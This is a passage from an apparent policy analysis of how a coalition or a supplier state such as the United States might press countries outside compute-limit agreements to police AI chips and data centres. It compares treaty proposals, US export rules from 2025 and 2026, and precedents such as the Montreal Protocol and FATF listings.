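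MIRI claims that partial adoption "is not a deal-breaker". Its main argument is that so few companies can make advanced chips that no country outside the agreement could replace them if the United States, China and their close allies all joined. But MIRI also considers it vital that countries with very large numbers of chips join, so its claim covers only agreements where the countries that stay out, even if there are many, have little compute between them. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the leading Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the limits elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

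The low training limit makes chips that are already outside the coalition a serious problem. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take two years to perform 10^24 FLOP. At the same rate, 100 would take about four months and 1,000 about 12 days. They expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. A non-party has no duty to declare its chips, and even if the coalition denies it new ones, it can still train past the limit with the old ones for as long as they work.

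McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, object that such agreements will never bind illiberal states, and that other nations would use American limits to catch up or race ahead. This is a strong argument against the United States limiting itself alone, but a weaker one against the MIRI draft, which binds China too and denies chips to all countries that stay out. McBride and Thierer also say that the high cost of training, which excludes many countries, is changing rapidly. This objection applies to any limit based on chips, and Scher and colleagues accept it. They estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, and would therefore ban research on better algorithms.

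The nuclear precedent is less encouraging than MIRI suggests. MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world can deal with countries that seek dangerous technology, but North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built the bomb despite severe sanctions. India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without ever joining the treaty. If a single superintelligence anywhere would be a catastrophe, as MIRI believes, limits on AI compute can't fail even once, and nonproliferation efforts failed with these four countries.

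Outsiders also have reason to fear abuse. A party could attack first, and the council that would review the attack afterwards decides by consensus, so the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself. A small country without a seat on the council might hide its chips because it did not trust the reviewers, even if it had no interest in superintelligence.

### No chips for "compute havens"

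*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a less severe penalty for outsiders. An international agency would set safeguards for advanced AI and check whether countries met them. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that did not meet the safeguards. Exports could resume once the state complied.

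Belfield expects a few chip-producing countries to enforce the limits out of self-interest. Once they had imposed rules on their own developers, they would not tolerate a "compute haven", a country that attracts business through weak rules as a tax haven does through low taxes. It would be enough for the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea to take part actively. If they refused to sell chips to a country, the effect would be felt quickly, because chips go out of date too fast to stockpile.

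There is some reason to doubt this, because Washington long tolerated Chinese companies renting chips in Southeast Asia, which kept business for American cloud providers. Governments may well tolerate a haven when their own companies profit from it. The comparison is imperfect, though, because those rentals undermined a policy against China and did not expose American developers to competition from firms with laxer safety rules.

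The agreement would begin by tracking chips through a registry, which could start with reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta). Each later buyer would join a chain of custody, and the last recorded holder would be responsible for any missing chip. With such a record, officials in Malaysia would have known whom to ask about re-exported chips. Features built into the chips could later report their location or limit their use.

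Belfield's controls would also cover far fewer goods than MIRI's. The most advanced AI chips are fewer than 1% of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips, so an outsider could still buy phones and cars. This makes the penalty easier to defend, but it also puts less pressure on a country with no ambitions in AI.

Belfield concedes that denying countries compute encourages smuggling, domestic chip production and algorithms that need less compute, and that countries such as Saudi Arabia may resent the hierarchy this creates. Epoch AI's later estimates of smuggling to China are hard to reconcile with Belfield's 2024 description of diversion as relatively small and insignificant.

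### Certifying countries

A third proposal would use access to both markets and chips as leverage. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, want an International AI Organization to certify that a country's regulation of civilian AI meets minimum standards. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting specialised chips to them.

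Penalties often fail because each state leaves it to others to impose them. Trager and colleagues propose making enforcement a condition of certification, so a country that kept trading with an uncertified one would risk losing its own certificate. Governments would then have to act together to avoid enforcing the rules. This works on small and medium-sized countries, but probably not on the largest. If the United States kept trading with an uncertified ally, the organisation would have to decertify the United States, and every other member would have to cut off AI trade with it, which few would do.

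The import ban would be difficult to apply to goods, because customs officers can't tell whether engineers used an uncertified country's AI to design a pump. AI services, which companies sell over the internet under contracts, would be easier to identify.

For countries that lack inspectors, the organisation could monitor companies directly as a service. This would suit Malaysia better than a penalty would, because its ministry does not know who its data centres' Chinese customers are. Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, suggest that a few major states could start the scheme and that their trade rules would draw in the rest. The scheme leaves out AI that governments build for their armed forces or intelligence services, so a certified country could still have a dangerous military project.

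| Proposal | What outsiders lose | How they regain it |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and possibly their AI facilities if someone there breaks the training limits | Join and accept monitoring |
| Belfield | Large quantities of the most advanced AI chips | Meet the agency's safeguards |
| Trager and colleagues | Sales of AI goods and services to certified states, and possibly chips | Pass and enforce national rules that meet the standards |

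All three make access depend on what a state does about AI on its own territory, and would give a free-rider a reason to act. The certification schemes better suit a country whose only failing is weak regulation, because it can regain access without accepting a halt to AI development.

### If an outsider starts to catch up

Any of these tools might fail, and the parties would then have to decide whether to keep limiting themselves. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that the NATO countries and China agree to cap training compute, while states with less but still significant ability to develop frontier AI stay out. No party can switch off another's chips, so parties comply mainly to protect their reputations. Finke recommends limits for a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set conditions for relaxing them. A party could also withdraw early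 in extraordinary circumstances.

Finke recommends that a party give four months' notice before withdrawing, which is at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a study of 86 international agreements. Finke's reasoning is that if a non-signatory acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre for them, the parties should be free to respond before it opens. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale site takes 12 months, but developers have completed one frontier data centre in about four.

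MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice to withdraw, during which the departing state must give up or disable its large clusters. If an outsider's data centre opened four months after construction began, a party that had given notice on the first day of construction would have to wait another eight months before it could legally build its own. MIRI accepts this delay because it wants the coalition to stop the outsider, and would regard a race to catch up as a disaster.

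Finke's four months make sense only if the cap is so high that exceeding it requires a new frontier-scale data centre. Under MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP, an outsider with 1,000 H100s in an existing building could exceed the cap in under two weeks, and no workable notice period would be short enough. Finke acknowledges that smaller sites could be quicker to build. The calculation also assumes that parties notice the construction on the first day, and they would be two months late if they took two months to notice it.

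A short notice period has the useful side effect of giving outside governments a reason not to treat the limits as permanent protection. The limits could disappear within months, partly because of what those governments themselves allow.

### Trade bans and money under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol is the best-known example of a treaty that penalised countries for staying out. Its parties had to ban CFC imports from non-parties from 1990 and CFC exports to them from 1993. They later banned imports from non-parties of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. A country could avoid these bans without joining if it reported its data and the parties agreed that it was meeting the treaty's limits.

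Twenty-four countries signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined. Its bans on trade with non-members probably helped, since a country outside would have lost both its suppliers and its export markets. But in 1990 the parties also created a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after pressing for such help. Because the trade bans and the fund were introduced within a few years of each other, their effects are hard to separate.

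Countries changed their conduct as well as their laws. The UN Environment Programme says that countries have phased out about 99% of ozone-depleting substances, though some countries would have cut them anyway, as the dispute over Murdoch and Sandler's results shows. But emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, rose after 2012, and scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, even though China had been a party to the treaty for two decades and had already banned production.

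Scientists discovered the CFC-11 emissions by sampling the air, which they could do without anyone's permission. No instrument can detect a few hundred chips in a warehouse that way. A compute coalition that copied the Montreal Protocol's trade bans would therefore find it much harder to tell whether a country outside it was following the limits and deserved an exemption.

### A tariff on everything

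In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus used a model of 15 world regions to study what would stop free-riding on climate policy. Members of his "climate club" would charge an agreed minimum price for carbon emissions and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. He tried carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a ton and tariffs of up to 10%.

Without a tariff, only clubs that cut emissions very little were stable. With a carbon price of $25 a ton and a tariff of a few per cent, nearly all the regions joined. At $100 a ton, even a 10% tariff could not sustain a large club, because staying out saved more than the tariff cost. A coalition that asks outsiders to give up profitable data centres is closer to the $100 case than one that asks them to report how many chips they host.

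Nordhaus preferred a uniform tariff to a charge on the carbon in each product because the carbon charge would be complicated and put too little pressure on non-members. The proposed bans on AI services would also put too little pressure on non-members. Malaysia, for example, earns money by hosting other countries' computers but sells few AI services of its own. A ban on those services would cost it little, while a small tariff on all its electronics would cost it a lot. However, members might not accept the higher prices that a tariff would bring.

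The model can't show whether a club changes how countries behave, because in the model every region that joins automatically charges the agreed price. In practice, a government could join, pass the required law and then not enforce it against companies that break it. The model also assumes that countries outside the club do not retaliate.

### Blacklists and banks

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), one of the models for the organisation Trager and colleagues propose, sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. It assesses each country and publishes lists of those with serious weaknesses. Most listed countries face no formal penalty, but banks treat a listing as a warning and may lend less or charge more.

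The political scientist Julia Morse found in 2019 that listing led international banks to move money away from the listed countries and significantly increased the number of countries with laws against financing terrorism. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that capital inflows fall by an average of 7.6% of GDP when a country is added to the "grey list", the milder of the two lists.

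Countries have improved their practice much less than their laws. In a 2022 review, the FATF reported that 76% of countries had satisfactorily put its recommendations into law or regulation, up from 36% in 2012. About half had adequate laws for finding out who really owns a company, but only 9% were doing so effectively. A government that wants to leave an FATF list quickly can pass a law within months, but training investigators takes years. These gaps came to light because the FATF now assesses effectiveness as well as law.

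Compute controls need something close to ownership rules, because smugglers often start by setting up a company whose owner nobody checks. A list for AI should therefore depend on the practice scores in the earlier scorecard. If it depended on the law scores, a country could get off the list by passing a statute that nobody enforced.

A public list would also work only if someone reacted to it. Banks lend to every country, but only a few companies sell advanced chips or build large data centres. Those companies might react strongly. Nvidia paused server shipments to Thailand and three of its neighbours while it studied a new American rule, even though it could lawfully have kept supplying some customers there. This suggests that a listing could do a host country great harm before any government imposed a penalty. But it would also hurt honest operators, and it would have little effect on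 a country that had never earned money from AI.

Ratings that list only the worst countries can encourage complacency. Officials in an unlisted country may conclude that their controls are adequate, when the assessors may only have found worse cases elsewhere. Publishing every country's scores, with the range of uncertainty, would reduce this danger.

### Does policing outsiders make them complacent?

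If a coalition promises to find and stop dangerous AI projects anywhere, outside countries that believe the promise have less reason to act themselves. MIRI says that a coalition led by the United States and China could sufficiently suppress AI development elsewhere. A minister in a small country might then reasonably ask why it should pay for its own inspectors.

A coalition's promise to enforce compute limits can affect an outside country's own efforts differently depending on whether the coalition is policing that country or protecting it. A government has more reason to watch its own companies if it expects sanctions, or an attack on a data centre, because of what happens on its territory. The promise is more likely to weaken effort in a country that expects the coalition to deal with other countries' companies.

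The effort model shows how much this could matter. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a bystander faces a 10% risk and spends $644m, which leaves it with $200m of expected harm. The coalition then promises to stop dangerous projects, and the bystander's officials believe it will stop 80% of them. They lower their estimate of the risk to 2% and cut spending to $322m.

| Share of projects that the coalition really stops | Bystander's spending | Expected harm to the bystander | Expected harm to all countries |
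|---|---|---|---|
| No promise | $644m | $200m | $800m |
| 80% | $322m | $200m | $800m |
| 50% | $322m | $500m | $2,000m |
| 40% | $322m | $600m | $2,400m |

If the coalition stops 80% of projects, as officials believe, nobody loses and the bystander saves $322m. If it stops only 50%, the bystander's combined spending and expected harm is $822m, slightly less than the original $844m. The bystander then has little reason to complain and may not notice that its estimate was wrong. But expected harm to all countries has more than doubled, because the bystander's effort had been protecting them too. If the coalition stops less than about 48%, the bystander is also worse off.

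A coalition has to make its enforcement threats public for them to deter anyone, even if this encourages complacency in countries outside it. But it can also be specific about what it will not do. MIRI's draft, for example, would let parties destroy an illegal cluster, but it would not require them to guard another country's hospitals against cyberattack or search its ports for smuggled chips. Telling outside governments this would make it harder for them to assume that the coalition would do these jobs for them.

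The coalition should also publish how often its inspectors fail. It could run exercises in which a friendly government hides a small cluster and inspectors try to find it, then report the share they missed. A high failure rate would be useful information for potential cheats, so the coalition might give the exact figure only to governments. A rough public figure would still be better than letting officials assume 80%.

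Countries outside the coalition would have even less reason to relax their own checks if their access to chips depended on them, as it could under Belfield's or Trager's scheme. A government that cut its inspectors would then lose access to chips, even if it believed the coalition could stop dangerous projects elsewhere.

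## What one state can do alone

Without waiting for a coalition, a state that controls the supply of chips can make other countries' access to them depend on those countries' conduct. The United States has begun to do this. A country outside every arrangement to limit AI compute can also find out what happens in its own data centres and prepare for what other countries' controls miss.

### How American law follows a chip abroad

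The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs US export controls. A 2018 law lets it regulate exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country, and lets it keep a list of foreign organisations that threaten US security. BIS can change these rules without first asking for public comment, as its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) notes.

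Suppose that a Taiwanese company builds servers around Nvidia chips and sells them to a data centre operator in Thailand. American law applies to the sale in several ways:

1. **The chips.** US jurisdiction covers some foreign-made goods that depend on American technology, including advanced AI chips. A chip stays covered after someone builds it into a foreign server, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).
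2. **The destination.** The seller needs a licence for certain countries. The controls of October 2022 were aimed mainly at China. A year later BIS extended some of them to Vietnam, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and others, because it had seen Chinese organisations using third countries to get restricted goods (Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023)). Thailand joined the list in November 2026.
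3. **The buyer's parent company.** Since 2023, a seller has needed a licence to supply a company with headquarters in China, even if the chips are going somewhere else.
4. **The use.** Since November 2026, the seller has also had to know who will rent the computing power.
5. **The Entity List.** A seller needs a licence to supply controlled goods to any organisation on this list. For some Chinese chip designers on it, foreign factories also need a licence before they can deliver the chips they have made, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains.

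The Taiwanese seller has a strong reason to comply, since BIS could put it on the Entity List too.

### The rule of November 2026

BIS released its rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the text. The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows that the site gives certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP. These companies have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

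TPP, or total processing performance, is a chip's peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The threshold in H100s is therefore

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 757.96

A data centre crosses the threshold when it provides 758 H100s. With Nvidia's newer B300 chips, it needs only 223, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

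At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 757 H100s would still take only about 16 days to pass the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, and about seven weeks to match the computing DeepSeek used to train V3. A Chinese company could apparently rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators. If it networked them to train one model, though, BIS would probably count the sites as "linked data centers" and add their computing power together.

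Suppliers must collect the data centre's checks on its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns each one. If the operator can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that the rule also covers customers from other countries that train models for Chinese companies. An operator that starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold after its chips have arrived needs its own licence.

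Separately, suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. Recipients with American headquarters are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. This exemption doesn't cover the remote-access control, so an American cloud company would apparently still need a licence to give ByteDance remote access to 758 H100s in its Singapore data centre. Holland & Knight also list the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies. This is probably because the rule restored older licence requirements for several groups of countries, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes.

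Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The grace period applies only to these existing services, although The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* reported that the whole rule would start after 90 days. BIS is taking comments until 19 January and could still change the text.

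### A penalty for governments that look away

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is a rule aimed mostly at companies, but in one passage the Commerce Department promises to monitor "for countries that tolerate evasion". The department says it will consider import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips and a lower status for the country in the US export control system. It may also put foreign companies involved in the evasion on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them.

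This is the closest thing in force to a penalty for an outsider's inaction, but it is weakened because the warning doesn't define "tolerate". Tolerating evasion could reasonably mean having no disclosure law, or only ignoring evidence that Washington has provided.

A host that improved its checks might also get more chips. When BIS reviews licence applications for the five countries, it will consider how effective each country's export controls are and how well its officials cooperate on enforcement. But BIS decides case by case, so no government can tell how much improvement would be enough. The rule's summary explains how the Commerce Secretary can add countries to the five but gives no test for removing one.

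In the effort model, a penalty works like additional harm. Let F be the expected penalty if the government does nothing, meaning its cost multiplied by its probability. If effort reduces that probability in the same proportion as it reduces the danger from AI, the best level of effort becomes

(1/k)·ln[(p·H + F)·k/c]

The table uses the earlier invented figures, with a true risk of 10%.

| Expected penalty for doing nothing | Spending if officials judge the risk correctly | Spending if officials believe it is 2% |
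|---|---|---|
| None | $644m | $322m |
| $1bn | $680m | $461m |
| $3bn | $738m | $599m |
| $15bn | $921m | $876m |

The penalty has the largest effect on the complacent government, because officials who think AI is safe can still fear losing their chips. An expected penalty of $3bn raises that government's spending by $277m and the well-informed government's by $94m. At $15bn, the well-informed government spends as much as it would if it counted the harm to everyone.

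These results depend on officials believing the threat. If they think Washington is only a third as likely to carry it out, the $3bn penalty counts as $1bn and the complacent government spends $461m instead of $599m. The model also assumes the money is spent on reducing danger. In practice, a government would spend it on whatever American officials check, currently chips and Chinese customers. It would have no new reason to test models or protect its hospitals.

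Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration the day before BIS released the rule, and it still became one of the five countries. Israel had signed too, and Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for Israeli advanced-chip designers that lack BIS's approval. A government watching this would learn that signing American declarations doesn't protect it from American controls. It might usefully conclude that only its conduct counts, but it might also conclude that nothing it does makes a difference.

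### The Diffusion Rule and the bills in Congress

The Biden administration had tried a much broader approach. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, published in January 2025, required licences worldwide for advanced chips and added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. It favoured 18 close allies and partners and limited how much computing power most other countries could receive.

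The Diffusion Rule let small buyers each import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or roughly 1,700 advanced chips, without a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. Data centre companies could import more if they met security and other conditions, and governments that made security commitments to Washington could get a larger quota. The rule therefore gave most outsiders a fairly clear way to get more chips in return for more security.

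| | Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Remote-access rule, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries affected | Nearly all, in tiers | Five named countries, and data centres anywhere abroad that serve restricted companies |
| What sets the limit | Where the chips go, and how many | Who uses the chips, and how many |
| Reward for effort | Larger allowances for meeting security conditions | Cooperation counts in licence decisions |
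| Closed model weights | Controlled | Not controlled |
| Status | Never enforced, now rescinded | In force since 19 November 2026 |

Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025, but BIS announced that month that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and America's partners. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments on AI Diffusion IFR* (2025) had objected that the quotas covered mainstream products, including some for gaming and education, and would push foreign buyers towards rival suppliers. The association's members would have lost sales, so its objection was unsurprising, but its point about rivals applies to any control that covers many countries.

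Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) reports that the Trump administration applied many of the same customer checks in individual deals with other countries. A host country could still get chips in exchange for security measures, but it had to negotiate the terms itself.

Bills in Congress would extend American reach further. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would add remote access to the 2018 export control law. That law covers the movement of items, whereas rented computing power is a service, so the November rule controls the chips that provide it. The bill would give the policy a firmer legal basis. The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location after export, which would help a customs service with few inspectors. The MATCH Act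 would press allied countries that make chipmaking equipment to match American limits. Congress can amend or drop a bill, so another government shouldn't reduce its own checks because it expects one to pass.

### The case for acting alone

The main advantage of unilateral controls is speed. Companies had to comply three days after BIS released its rule, whereas a coalition might spend years negotiating one. Controls on supply also work to some extent without the host government's help. If a Thai operator refuses to name its customers, a cautious supplier will stop selling to it, even if Thailand has no disclosure law.

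Requiring every supplier to ask the same questions also helps a host country that wants to check customers more strictly. Before November, a country that checked data centre customers could expect to lose them to its neighbours. Now operators there face the same questions about Chinese ownership, so a strict host can expect to lose fewer customers. In the effort model, this lowers the cost of effort and may also raise q, the chance that other routes are closed.

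### The case against

American pressure may replace a host government's effort instead of adding to it. Suppliers must give BIS what they learn about customers if it asks, but they have no such duty to officials in Malaysia or Brazil. Those officials could decide they don't need their own register because the Americans have one. They would then know less than the US government about data centres on their own territory, and would have no information of their own if BIS later dropped the rule.

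Resentment is harder to assess, because a small country that needs American chips would probably respond mildly in public however angry it was. Singapore's public response was mild. Josephine Teo, its minister for digital development, said there was still a strong basis for cooperation with Washington (The Straits Times' *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*). Its ministries repeated that they do not condone companies using the country to get round other countries' export controls (The Business Times' *Singapore to ‘carefully’ study new US advanced semiconductor export controls*).

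Singapore has some grounds to complain that it ended up on the same list as countries that had done less. Teo said that Singapore began investigating Megaspeed on its own in February 2025 and learned only around June that BIS was also interested in the company (CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*). It then asked for American help, including information, and got little.

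The exemption for American companies makes the policy look partly commercial. A Singaporean cloud company now needs a licence for chips that Amazon can install nearby without one. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, yet the United States licenses its sale to China while requiring a licence to send it to Malaysia. Each decision may have good reasons, but a Malaysian official could fairly doubt that they reflect a consistent view of the danger.

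Some hosts may look for other suppliers. For now, Chinese companies cannot make enough advanced chips to replace Nvidia's. BIS has also tried to discourage the switch, warning in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips "risks violating" US export rules, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. If Chinese production grows, each country that switches will put some of its computing power beyond American controls, and the threat to withhold chips will weaken.

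The most serious objection is that other countries cannot plan on a policy that changes so often.

| Date | Change in US policy |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | BIS offers approved foreign data centres chips without individual licences |
| January 2025 | BIS publishes the Diffusion Rule |
| May 2025 | BIS says that it will not enforce it |
| September 2025 | BIS extends Entity List restrictions to companies that listed organisations own by half or more |
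| November 2025 | BIS suspends that extension for a year |
| January 2026 | BIS sets conditions for selling some advanced chips to China |
| 9 November 2026 | BIS prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027 |
| 16 November 2026 | BIS releases the remote-access rule, which also abolishes the 2024 offer to data centres |

Officials elsewhere might discount American threats after the suspension of the ownership rule. Treasury Secretary Bessent announced the suspension as part of trade talks with China (K&L Gates' *White House Announces One-Year Suspension Of BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025)), and its new end date matches that of the two countries' trade truce, according to National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026). If Washington will trade away one control, a host may expect it to trade away others. American offers may not last either. Export Compliance Daily (2024) described the 2024 offer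 to data centres as a way to speed up exports, but a company that had invested in security to qualify for it would have found the programme gone two years later.

BIS also says in the new rule that its 2023 controls already covered chips in data centres where a Chinese company remotely used more than half of the computing power. It advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deals "contestable", and The Straits Times reported that such rentals were legal until November. Nvidia had told its cloud partners to keep Chinese business to 49%, just below the threshold, which suggests that it at least saw the risk. If BIS is right, some of the rentals that Malaysia permitted were illegal under American law, but Malaysian officials could hardly have known that when American lawyers still disagree about it.

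A supplier state could meet some of these objections without giving up its leverage. It could publish what a country has to do to get off the list, share what it learns about customers with the host government, and give notice before it changes the terms. These steps would give a country outside the limits more to gain from making an effort.

### What an outsider can do for itself

A government can find out what is in its own data centres without anyone's permission, starting with a register of large sites. The US Bureau of Industry and Security already requires monthly reports on shipments to exempt American recipients in the five countries, listing each shipment's parties and their parent companies, destination, product, total processing performance, quantity and date. The host government could ask every importer for the same details, at little extra cost to those that already collect them.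 Unlike Malaysia's latest plan, the register should include Chinese-made chips.

The size threshold will need to fall as algorithms improve. At the eight-month halving rate given earlier, it would drop from 1,000 H100-equivalents to 125 within two years. The register should measure sites in TPP, since a few hundred new chips can do the work of a thousand older ones. The list would be valuable to thieves and spies, so the government should publish totals but not addresses.

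Customer checks should cover more than American law requires. BIS asks about owners in embargoed countries, but a criminal group or a reckless developer could come from anywhere. The host country could require operators to identify every customer that rents more than a set amount, and to keep records of large training runs. Operators bound by confidentiality agreements, as many in Malaysia are, would need a law that overrides those agreements. The main drawback of acting alone is that some customers may leave for countries with looser checks.

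A small country can test models without building a large laboratory. It can run open-weight models itself, and AISI and others publish test results for some of the best models. It can save its money for questions that foreign testers won't answer, such as whether a model can attack its own hospitals' software or help with fraud in its own languages. One simple test would compare how long the hospitals take to install a security fix with how long a model takes to turn that fix into an attack.

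A state can also require companies to report incidents quickly. With a legal deadline of a few days, Australian officials might have heard about the Medicare break-in much sooner. A small country may struggle to enforce this against a foreign developer, but it can require its own hospitals, banks and data centres to report what they see. It could then share the reports with its neighbours, who may face the same attackers.

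The measure most directly aimed at complacency is a regular review of what other countries' controls do not cover. A country that hosts American chips might begin its first review with the November rule.

| What the rule leaves uncovered | What the host could do |
|---|---|
| Chinese companies' access to as many as 757 H100s at one site | Register much smaller sites |
| Customers with no link to an embargoed country | Check all large customers |
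| Chinese-made chips, apart from a warning against using them | Count them in the register |
| Computing power that Chinese companies rent inside the United States | Ask Washington what checks apply |
| Model weights that anyone can copy | Test open models and prepare defences |

The review should also cover what would happen if the controls lapsed and how long the country would need to replace them. Publishing it twice a year seems often enough, with an extra edition whenever the United States changes its rules. Each edition should repeat the same forecast question about the risk. Its writers shouldn't work for the ministry that attracts data centre investment, because that ministry has a reason to conclude that the controls are sufficient.

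Even a self-interested government should find some of these measures worthwhile. Testing, incident reports and the review help protect its own people whatever its neighbours do. The register and customer checks mostly protect other countries, so a free-rider would neglect them unless it gained something in return. Better access to chips could be enough of an incentive for the five countries on BIS's list, if BIS gives real weight to cooperation when it decides on licences.

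## Choosing a measure for a particular country

A coalition or supplier state needs to know why a country outside the limits does so little before choosing among these tools, because a measure that changes one government's conduct may have no effect on another that looks the same from outside.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

| Main cause | Measure that fits | A poor match, and the likely result |
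|---|---|---|
| Complacency | Evidence about the remaining risk | A penalty, which produces paperwork |
| Free-riding | Rewards and penalties that depend on conduct | A warning, which tells officials what they know |
| Lack of means | Money, training and equipment | A penalty, which leaves even less to spend |
| Rejection of the controls | A say in their terms | A briefing, which officials take for propaganda |

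Penalizing a complacent government improves only what the coalition checks, and only while the threat of a penalty lasts. If the coalition counts customer declarations, the ministry will collect them, but few people there will care whether they are true.

Warning a free-rider, whose officials already know the danger, costs the coalition the months it spends waiting for an effect.

Help can also go to a government that does not need it. If a coalition pays for 50 inspectors in a country that could afford its own, and the government then moves 40 of its existing inspectors to other work, the country ends up with only ten more inspectors than before.

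If officials who reject the controls are given a say in the terms, they may use it to weaken the controls. A coalition could let these officials help decide who inspects and how a country appeals against a listing, but not whether inspections take place.

Causes often overlap, and an analyst will seldom be sure which is the main one. It makes sense to start by sharing information with the country, because this takes little effort and the country's response helps identify the cause. The coalition should set a deadline of perhaps six months for this step, since a free-rider has an incentive to keep asking for more evidence.

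A government's response to a penalty reveals much less. For example, a complacent government and a free-riding one would both say what Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said in late November. According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*, he said "we will comply" with the relevant country's rules and described the changes as "just tightening up controls" in response to the Nvidia affair.

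### How large the penalty must be

A hypothetical country earns $1.5bn a year from data centres that hardly check their customers. Its officials rate the risk from AI about the same as the expert panel does, and it has enough trained inspectors. The country is probably free-riding, encouraged by the income from hosting, so the coalition offers it membership and threatens a penalty.

Proper checks would cost $0.1bn a year and, in the worst case, drive away all of the $1.5bn. Membership is worth $0.6bn a year. The government thinks there is a 0.4 probability that the coalition would carry out its threat. It complies if the benefit of membership plus the expected penalty is at least what it gives up. With X as the yearly penalty in billions of dollars, that means

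0.6 + 0.4·X ≥ 1.5 + 0.1

so X must be at least 2.5. If another supplier can replace half of the membership benefit, only $0.3bn of it counts, and X must be at least 3.25.

| Case (invented figures) | Yearly penalty needed |
|---|---|
| As described | $2.5bn |
| Another supplier replaces a tenth of the membership benefit | $2.65bn |
| Another supplier replaces half of it | $3.25bn |
| The probability of a penalty is 0.2 | $5bn |
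| Half the data centre income survives the checks | $0.625bn |
| The coalition pays $0.5bn a year towards the lost income | $1.25bn |

The penalty in the first case is larger than the income it is meant to put at risk. If the coalition can do no more than shut down the loosely checked data centres, the country would lose $1.5bn, and the threat works only if the probability of a shutdown is at least two thirds. A coalition that can only deny chips would do better to make the penalty more certain, or to help the data centres find customers who don't mind being checked.

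These figures are yearly, so a single fine would have to cover every year in which the country could go on earning. Over five years, ignoring interest, that would be $12.5bn.

The calculation also leaves out the harm that checks would prevent in the country itself. If the checks would prevent $0.5bn of harm a year and officials know this, the necessary penalty falls from $2.5bn to $1.25bn. If officials think the checks would prevent only $0.1bn, it falls only to $2.25bn. Where a government is both complacent and unwilling to give up income, a convincing briefing could therefore reduce the penalty the coalition has to threaten by $1bn.

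Real losses are harder to estimate. The Malaysian bank CIMB estimated that in a worst case, where the new American rule disrupted data centres for six months and postponed a quarter of construction, GDP growth in 2027 would be 0.19 percentage points lower. The economy grew by 5.5% in the third quarter of 2026, so this seems a small loss to have prompted Malaysia's promise of full compliance. Malaysia may be more concerned about American investors, who accounted for about RM60bn of approved investment in the first nine months of 2026, compared with RM38bn from China, according to The Straits Times.

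### Threats that nobody believes

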